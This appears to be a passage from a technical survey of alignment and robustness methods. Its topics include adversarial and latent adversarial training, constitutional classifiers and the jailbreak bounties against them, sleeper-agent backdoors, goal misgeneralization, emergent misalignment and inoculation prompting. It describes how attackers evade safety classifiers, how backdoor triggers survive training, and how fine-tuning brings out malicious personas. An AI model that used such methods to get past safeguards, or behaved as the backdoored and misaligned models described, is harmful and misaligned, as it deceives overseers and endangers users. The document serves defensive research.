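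Other evidence is mostly unfavourable to SAEs as detectors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods gave no consistent gain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered 9% of those features. Moustafa and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary activations from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B for detecting deception. Average AUROC across their probes differed by at most 0.04 on each of four datasets, and ordinary activations did better on the two where the difference exceeded 0.01. For a lie detector, a probe on ordinary activations is the better place to start, and an SAE is more useful for finding accidental patterns in the detector's training data.

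## Making good behaviour hold on adversarial inputs

A probe can flag bad behaviour, but someone who keeps trying may find an input that it misses. Adversarial training is meant to remove the behaviour instead. Researchers search for inputs or internal changes that make a model fail, then train the model to behave well despite them. The method comes from image classification, where researchers had a precise definition of failure and an efficient way to find failures, but neither carries over easily to language models.

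### Adversarial training for images

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier fail, because an image contains so many numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01, and an attacker may shift each number by 3% of the brightness range. Random shifts mostly cancel out and change the classifier's score by about 0.02. If the attacker instead raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative weight, the score changes by about 0.92.

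Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the loss. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that alter no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. Training alternates between two steps:

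1. For each image, search for the most damaging change in $S$. The search repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. This is projected gradient descent.
2. Replace the images with their damaged versions and update the weights as usual.

If the loss is low at the true inner maximum, no change in $S$ can fool the network on those images. But the search might miss that maximum, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together, which suggests that an attacker using gradients would struggle to find a change with a much higher loss.

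Their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time under the strongest attack they tried. For small colour photographs the figure was 46%, which was good for 2017 but far from a solution. These results apply only to changes inside $S$, so they don't cover an attacker who rotates the image.

### What changes with language models

The inner search is much harder with text than with images, because gradient descent relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and words can't be changed by small amounts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that automated searches over text are so inefficient that human experts still find the best attacks. A developer who trains against an automated search is therefore training against weaker attacks than a real adversary could find.

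There is also no obvious $S$. Image researchers had to limit the size of the change, because a large enough change turns a cat into a dog, and then "dog" is the right answer. But a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent no matter how someone words the request, so every possible text belongs in $S$.

Failure is also harder to recognize, because whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* calls for benchmarks that measure whether an attacker gets answers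 that would help in practice. Such benchmarks also need to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work on these problems may produce little meaningful progress. They have a point about general robustness, since defending against even small changes to images remains a largely unsolved problem. But developers can try for the narrower goal of making attacks slow and expensive on a few dangerous subjects, and they have made measurable progress on it.

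### Training on adversarial prompts

The most direct adaptation of the image method uses a set of harmful requests, the refusals the developer wants, and an automated attack. It changes only the model's weights, so the new model takes no more compute to run than the old one.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tried adversarial training on language models turned into classifiers, such as spam detectors. This avoids having to judge harm, because an email either is spam or isn't. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

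Defending chat models in this way takes more computation, since finding each adversarial prompt requires a long search. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested one such method, R2D2, on Llama-2-7B. It used 6,558 times as many passes through the network as simply training the model on refusals. Afterward, each of six kinds of attack succeeded at most about 7% of the time, compared with up to 28% on the original model. The defended model also refused about 6% of harmless requests, up from about 2%.

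### Adversarial training on activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the search through text by changing the model's activations, which are continuous. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and $g$ the part that turns activations into an answer. For each prompt the researcher supplies a good answer $y$ and a bad one $\tilde y$. The adversary looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the bad answer likely:

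$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

The researcher then updates the weights to lower $L(g(f(x)+\delta), y)$, making the good answer likely despite that change. Working with activations makes the gradient search and the size limit possible again. Sheshadri and colleagues changed activations only at the prompt's tokens, in four layers spaced through the network. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary conversations or penalized departures from the original model's answers to them.

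On Llama-2-7B, the full method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure and refused about 4% of harmless requests. It needed nine times as many passes as refusal training, but over 700 times fewer than R2D2 and 36 times fewer GPU hours. On Llama-3-8B, the most successful of the six attacks worked 49% of the time against the original model, 14% after refusal training and 7% after the full method. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

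The full method also perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. On Llama-2, perturbing only the embeddings brought every attack's success rate below 5%, so perturbing deeper layers accounts for only part of the gain. The remaining success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the answers the automated judge labelled harmful were not. But they were also still able to jailbreak their own model by hand.

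A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows which values of $\delta$ in activation space correspond to a prompt that someone could type. In an image, the size limit $\varepsilon$ limits how visible the change can be, but in activation space the researchers had to choose it by trying several values. Training may therefore waste effort on states that no prompt can produce and miss reachable ones that lie beyond $\varepsilon$. Another limitation is that all of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

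### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers. These take the user's request, the model's answer or both as input, and output a probability of harm. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explaining school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify a restricted chemical. A language model without safety training then generated requests and answers of both kinds, and other models translated, paraphrased and disguised them. The researchers trained two classifiers on this data. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer after each new token, so it can stop the answer before it is complete.

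The best-known results come from two versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product anyone could sell. A later version, which the human attackers never faced, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of the traffic than the unprotected model and added 23.7% to the cost of running it.

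*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-classifier design. Each was a method that got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and four worked on all eight. One cause was that a classifier that reads only the answer lacks the context that makes it harmful. The researchers therefore used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This was safer but needed 50% more compute, so they put less compute-intensive screens in front of it.

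| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Compute relative to the older system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

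The 3.5% is a share of the older safeguards' cost. If those safeguards added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones add less than 1%.

Most of the saving in the final system comes from a probe on the guarded model's activations. Like the Gemini system, this one sends only doubtful cases, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the probe's score with the classifier's, which works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

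Training a probe to judge an answer while the model is still writing it raises an awkward problem. The labels apply to whole exchanges. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards 50% throughout the paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ at each token $t$, then weighted each token's loss by

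$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

A token that scores −4 gets about 1/400 of the weight of one that scores 2, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the loss, as it should, because a single alarm would cut the answer off.

The low refusal rate is well supported, since it comes from a month of real traffic. The improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, so even if security had not improved, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming finds are independent. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system in about 1,700 hours, but the bounty programme hadn't found one in the two-classifier cascade either, and experts outside the programme later found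 one with considerable effort and automated tools.

Evading the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32% and 49% under two of the methods that could evade the older classifiers. That loss would matter to an attacker who needs dozens of correct steps in a row, although a better method might avoid it.

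### Testing against someone who adapts

Image researchers were slow to learn that a defence can stop every existing attack and still be weak. The right test is an adaptive attack, designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), adaptive attacks defeated more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning venues.

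The same paper predicted that outsiders would rarely do this for language models, because the tests cost too much. This was too pessimistic, at least for well-funded teams. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences adaptively and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though the papers introducing the majority of them had reported attack success near zero. Many of the researchers worked at large AI companies, so cost may still stop a university group from checking its rivals' work.

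Static tests remain useful during development, when a researcher needs to compare many variants quickly. But reporting the best variant's score as a measure of its security is misleading, because the variant may have overfitted to the fixed list of prompts used in the test.

Anthropic's bounty programme is an example of a more serious test. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system worked, paid them according to how many questions they got answered, and for most of the programme let them try again after learning which answers had counted. The programme also exposed a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which testing the classifier alone would not have caught. Many of the highest-scoring reports came from exploiting the automatic grading rather than getting past the safeguards, which is another reason to read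 the successful cases.

An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attacker spent. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, on both defended and undefended models, so a defence that withstands an hour of attack may not withstand a week. Researchers should plot success against attempts or computing time, while holding fixed the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. It helps to attack only examples that the model handled correctly beforehand, as Howe and colleagues did, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

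Most defences also stay the same after release, while attackers keep learning. A defence could instead respond to a user's earlier behaviour, as a bank does when it locks an account after several wrong passwords. Anthropic lists such safeguards as an underexplored problem.

### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Making a model larger doesn't reliably make it more robust. Howe and colleagues (2025) compared models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. On film reviews, one attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a 12-billion-parameter one. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another about 50 times smaller, and on a task about comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

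Larger models benefited more from adversarial training. They needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each example took more computation to process. They were also more robust when the attack differed somewhat from the one used in training. No model of any size was reliably robust against a very different type of attack.

For a fixed model size, attackers had the advantage. Let $D$ be the computation the developer spends on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. The measurements roughly follow

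$$A = k D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, a developer who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. Larger models had a higher $k$, however, so defence could eventually become cheaper than attack if that trend continues. Applying the trend to the models that companies now sell is a long extrapolation from small classifiers.

Results for safety classifiers are similar. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers became more robust as model size increased, across five sizes. A year later Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers, a linear probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe made up for its small size by reading the activations of a much larger model. However, those attackers had not been trying to fool the probe, and it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions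 than the fine-tuned classifier did.

Developers have to repeat the tests after each round of training for models of any size, as the slip in GPT-6.2 Astra's jailbreak resistance showed. Building safeguards that survive fine-tuning by someone else is even harder.

### Failures nobody knows to look for

Adversarial training corrects the failures that the search for adversarial inputs finds. It can miss a model that behaves well until deployment, which is the case sceptics of current methods worry about.

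*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) demonstrated the problem in a model that was deliberately given a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The model behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it.

The training objective helps explain why. If the search never produces the trigger, the model already behaves well on every example it sees, so the loss doesn't push it to change what it does in 2024. If the search finds bad behaviour without the trigger, the model can lower its loss by detecting the trigger more accurately, which from the outside looks the same as becoming safe.

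The experiment shows that if a model acquired such behaviour, a good record after adversarial training wouldn't prove that the behaviour was gone. The researchers put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop it on their own.

Later work found that changing a model's activations can bring out behaviour that a search over prompts misses. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had given backdoors, so that a trigger made them produce harmful answers, and trained them to prefer harmless answers without using the triggers. A reward model then scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer. With its trigger present, one model averaged −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after latent adversarial training, which changes activations during training. The same model scored about 4 without the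 trigger. The method also worked on the other four models, and scores on a general knowledge exam were less than one percentage point lower than after ordinary preference training.

This solves the version of the *Sleeper Agents* problem in which the trigger is unknown but the behaviour is roughly known, although Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it solves the problem as posed. Their adversary looked for changes that produce harmful answers, which is also what the backdoor produced. This is a real advance, because a developer who worries about sabotaged code can use examples of it in the same way, but the developer has to have thought of sabotage to supply those examples.

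An untargeted adversary looks for any change that makes the good answer less likely, so it doesn't need to know the failure in advance. On jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues found that training with an untargeted adversary worked about as well as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse against others, so not knowing the failure can make the training less effective. They didn't test how well either version works against a planted behaviour unlike anything in the training data. A researcher with one GPU could test this by planting two unrelated backdoors in a small model, training against the behaviour of one, and checking whether the other remains.

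## Controlling how fine-tuning generalizes to new situations

Training examples usually fit more than one rule that a model could learn. If every photograph of a cow also shows grass, a classifier that detects grass does as well as one that detects cows, until it is shown a cow on a beach. Grass is a spurious correlation, like question length in the weak-to-strong experiments. The developer can fix this by collecting photographs of cows on beaches. Alignment problems are rarely this easy to fix, because an honest model and one that says what its graders accept may give different answers only to questions nobody can check.

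### Learning the wrong goal in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level, has to dodge enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

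"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward stood for. To tell this apart from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One treats it as the path of an agent pursuing some reward function, the other as the output of a device with no goal. The agent has misgeneralized if it earns little reward and, on average,

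$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

An incompetent agent mostly gets stuck, but one with the wrong goal can use its skills to do damage.

The test score alone can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the standard agent probably got most of those coins only because they were in its path.

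When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, goal generalization improved greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But the researchers already knew that position was the ambiguous feature. In another of the 2021 experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Either colour or shape could have identified the goal in training, so a designer who wanted agents to seek lines would have had to think of including red ones.

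### When a good average hides a bad group

Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognize correct answers, and most of the correct answers in its data are long. It compares two models on 10,000 invented test cases:

| Group | Cases | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 4,800 | 99% | 92% |
| Wrong and short | 4,800 | 99% | 92% |
| Correct and short | 200 | 40% | 92% |
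| Wrong and long | 200 | 30% | 92% |
| **All** | 10,000 | 96.4% | 92% |

Model A has the higher average accuracy, but it mostly measures length and accepts 70% of the long wrong answers. If all four groups became equally common, its accuracy would fall to 67%, while model B's would stay at 92%. That shift is likely if the company uses the classifier as a reward, because a model trained against it would learn to write long answers.

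Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it favours model A. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and co-authors applied to neural networks in 2019, minimizes the loss of the worst group $g$ instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$. At each step it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and trains on the weighted loss. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight of a group with a loss of 2 grows about 21% in one step relative to the weight of a group with a loss of 0.1. Sagawa and co-authors had to add strong regularization or early stopping, because a large network can fit every training example in every group, which leaves no group with a high loss.

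Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and co-authors proposed in the same year, uses data from several environments, such as different websites. It looks for features that have the same best final classifier in all of them. If long answers are correct 90% of the time on one website and 60% on another, the best weight for length differs between the two, so a model that relies on length can't be optimal on both. The usual version minimizes

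$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $w$ rescales the model's output. The penalty is zero if no small rescaling would lower the loss in any environment. Rosenfeld and co-authors later showed that even in a simple linear setting, IRM can need more environments than there are spurious features.

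A third approach keeps several rules alive instead of choosing one in advance. The researcher trains two or more models on the same labels and pushes them to disagree on unlabelled data. For two classifiers that give "yes" probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, Pagliardini and co-authors (2022) add the loss

$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big]$$

on the unlabelled examples. One model may then learn length and the other correctness. In a similar method from the same year, Lee, Yao and Finn use a few extra labels to pick the better model. The unlabelled data must include cases where the rules differ, such as long wrong answers.

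In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reimplemented the leading methods for generalizing to unfamiliar domains, tuned them all with equal care, and found that ordinary training did about as well as any of them. They also pointed out that many papers never said how to choose settings without data from the target domain.

Later work mostly supports them. In 2021 the WILDS benchmark tested specialized methods on shifts from real applications, such as new hospitals, and the methods didn't consistently beat ordinary training. Group DRO has a better record when the group labels are good, but simpler methods often match it. Idrissi and co-authors got competitive worst-group accuracy just by balancing the groups. Kirichenko and co-authors had similar success retraining only a network's last layer on a small balanced set. Ordinary training had apparently learned the right features but given them too little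 weight. Balancing is therefore a good first method to try when group labels are available.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming. This is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples.

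The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and co-authors counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 preregistered questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the total.

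Two control datasets helped explain the finding. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second control used the same insecure code, the difference seemed to come from what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

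The evidence from the second control now looks weaker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data, then presented the test questions as material for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while a model trained on secure code almost never did. GPT-4o barely showed the effect (0.3%). In Nadaf's runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the educational data produced slightly more misalignment than the plain insecure code, so the original contrast may not hold for smaller models.

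The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, even though the model had only a score to learn from and no malicious text to imitate.

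### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The most likely explanation is again that two rules fit the 6,000 examples, "write insecure code when asked for code" and "be a malicious assistant". Soligo and co-authors found that the broader rule is easier for the model to learn because it takes smaller changes to the weights and gives a more stable solution.

Wang and colleagues looked for that broader rule inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features, ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had strengthened them, and tested the top 1,000 by adding each to the model's activations. Ten had a strong effect. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. SAEs have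 been disappointing as lie detectors, but here one gave the researchers a good hypothesis to test.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So fine-tuning probably makes a character that the model learned in pretraining more likely to appear, rather than teaching the model to be malicious from scratch.

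The effect is also easy to mismeasure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates can differ a lot in which behaviours have changed, and that a loss of capability can be mistaken for misalignment. Training time also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell, so a dataset may look safer only because the model has learned less from it.

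It is still unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning causes misalignment by accident, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites proposals on this question. Zhang and colleagues trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning damaging earlier safety training, whatever the new data contains.

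### Mixing in ordinary data

A developer who can't inspect every example needs a way to stop the broad lesson while leaving the narrow one intact. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several on Qwen2.5-7B, using four datasets of insecure code or bad legal, medical and security advice. These are averages over the four, each from a single run:

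| Remedy during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen by loss gap | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding an "evil" direction to activations | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
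| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |

The values in the last column should stay high because the bad answers stand in for whatever a customer wants the model to learn. A remedy that lowers them also interferes with the task.

Mixing in ordinary conversations did best overall, particularly with the right conversations. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues computed the loss of each candidate answer under the aligned model ($L_{\text{al}}$) and its average loss under several misaligned ones ($L_{\text{mis}}$), then ranked the candidates by

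$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, so training on it pushes against the bad persona. They also removed refusals, which scored well but made the model less coherent.

The penalty for departing from the original model is the familiar KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions. It failed badly when the task required a real change. On arithmetic problems with the operators' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy and the penalized model 0%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so whether it does harm depends on the task.

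Mixing in ordinary data can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat data. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to put its answer in a Python string, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. In another test, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones contained fish. The model behaved well when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

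They call this conditional misalignment. The ordinary data had taught the model when to behave well, but cues from the bad data still triggered the misaligned behaviour. Training on good data afterwards helps more but has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code. But after 10,000 examples of good chat, Dubiński and colleagues still found about ten times as much misalignment with the coding prompt as without it, although the rate was only 0.41%.

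### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unasked:

1. Name the unwanted trait.
2. Write a system prompt that requests it, and check that the prompt brings it out in the original model.
3. Add the prompt to the training examples and fine-tune as usual.
4. Use the model without the prompt.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment made them cause much less of it, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

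Their explanation is that the model already gives the bad answers a higher probability when the prompt asks for them, so the loss creates less pressure to change its behaviour everywhere. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code gave no protection. In a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), prompts that brought out the trait more strongly in the original model tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings.

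The method therefore works poorly if the model won't follow the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out any bad advice, perhaps because the models refused. The researchers had to test ten rewordings to find a better prompt. Failure to follow the prompt may also explain why inoculation was weak on the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, though nobody checked that directly.

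Inoculation can also create a trigger for the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts in the same format as those 90 examples. Inoculating with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated the persona in most runs when there was no system prompt, but the same prompt brought it back nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought it back, although results varied greatly between runs.

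Training on answers the model wrote itself reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt produced misalignment in 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers after the model was trained on its own text, and in 21.6% after it was trained on another model's. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in production reinforcement learning to limit misalignment that starts with reward hacking.

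*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to revive the behaviour if it produced activations similar to those during inoculated training. Similarity of activations predicted this better than similarity of text. The result covers only two behaviours in one model family, but it suggests a way to search for prompts that trigger the behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports less conditional misalignment when researchers combined inoculation with training on the model's reports about itself.

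### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

If a model's activations contain a direction for the malicious persona, a researcher can remove it while the model trains. Casademunt and co-authors named this concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept. On every forward pass, the researcher replaces the activation vector $h$ with

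$$h - VV^\top h$$

so that training can't lower the loss by using those directions.

To find them, Nadaf ran the same response through a Qwen model twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. The response text was identical, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly talking. Removing the main directions of that difference throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the main directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

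Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a gentler version. They compared a normal Llama-3.1-8B with a misaligned copy and kept 20 SAE features that could cause misalignment in the first and repair it in the second. For each feature $k$ that misalignment strengthens, they added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss,

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation, and reversed the sign for features that misalignment weakens. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature in the bad direction. Averaged over six subjects, it reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, with 2.7 percentage points more incoherent answers and about 4% less of the narrow behaviour.

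When training continued for several epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty, and new features in the same layer could now produce it. Penalizing those features too helped, but the researchers could find them only after misalignment had returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report that their method gives a better trade-off than inoculation or a KL penalty, but they didn't compare it with carefully chosen ordinary data, which performed best in the other comparison.

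Adding the unwanted direction during training, as in the table, works more like inoculation. The model doesn't need to learn the trait because the researcher already supplies it. This method failed in reinforcement learning, where the model must produce good answers to get any reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%, but with a strong "evil" direction added, accuracy fell to 38%.

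### When nobody can name the groups

Most of these tools depend on someone knowing what could go wrong. Group DRO needs a label for each group, inoculation needs a description of the trait, and BLOCK-EM needs a model that already shows the failure. Before 2025, few people would have thought to divide coding data by what it implied about the programmer's character.

In alignment, the group that matters most may be the answers that fooled the graders. Anyone who could label that group would already have the correct labels. Dividing the data into environments doesn't help much either. If people graded all the data, "true" and "acceptable to graders" may go together in every environment, and IRM then can't distinguish them. Having better graders in some environments than in others could help, for example if experts had checked part of the data.

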